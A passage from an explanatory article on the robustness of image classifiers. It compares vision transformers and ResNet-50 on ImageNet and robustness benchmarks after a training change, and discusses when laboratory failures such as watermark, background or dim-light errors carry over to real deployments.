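| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 79.1% → 81.4% | 41.6% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 19.9% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 78.3% → 78.8% | 40.5% → 43.7% | 24.0% → 16.4% |
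| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 80.1% → 80.0% | 43.0% → 43.8% | 18.9% → 19.5% |
| DeiT-B (vision transformer) | 81.9% → 81.9% | 45.6% → 47.7% | 17.7% → 16.8% |

The models also became better at recognising small objects, and the transformers' background gaps narrowed. The DeiT models, whose training already included stronger alterations, gained the least, and DeiT-S became slightly less accurate on several of the robustness tests.

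Some of these gains are larger than the improvement in ImageNet accuracy would predict. After the change, ViT-S is about as accurate on ImageNet as the original DeiT-B but four points more accurate on ImageNet-R. The gains on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, are less convincing. A larger transformer, ViT-B, gained 3.5 points on ImageNet and 16 on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so a 3.5-point gain on ImageNet would predict a gain of at least 28 on ImageNet-A.

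Li and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Nauen and colleagues, whose training varies background, position and size together. A network trained this way can't easily replace one of these cues with another, but it could still come to rely more on a cue that the training doesn't vary, such as a watermark.

### When does a test result transfer?

A failure in a test is likely to recur in use if the tested condition occurs there at a similar strength and causes errors for the same reason. ResNet-50's large drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W matters for web shops' product pictures, many of which have watermarks, but not for photographs straight from a phone. A failure at five stops below normal exposure matters little for a camera in a well-lit room, since the classifiers in SNAP did best within two stops of the automatic setting.

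It is harder to check why a classifier fails than to check the conditions under which it fails. New camera sites have new backgrounds, but cropping away most of the background removed only half of the extra error. Fixing only the classifier's reliance on background would therefore still have left it doing much worse at new sites. General traits are even less reliable as predictors. A preference for shape, for example, does not reliably predict robustness.

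Photographs taken where a classifier is used can help to check the cause of its errors. In the dim warehouse, a tester could photograph a few dozen objects under the existing lamps and again with an extra lamp, changing nothing else. If the extra light corrects most of the errors, the laboratory result about dim light applies there. If the errors remain, poor light is not the main problem.
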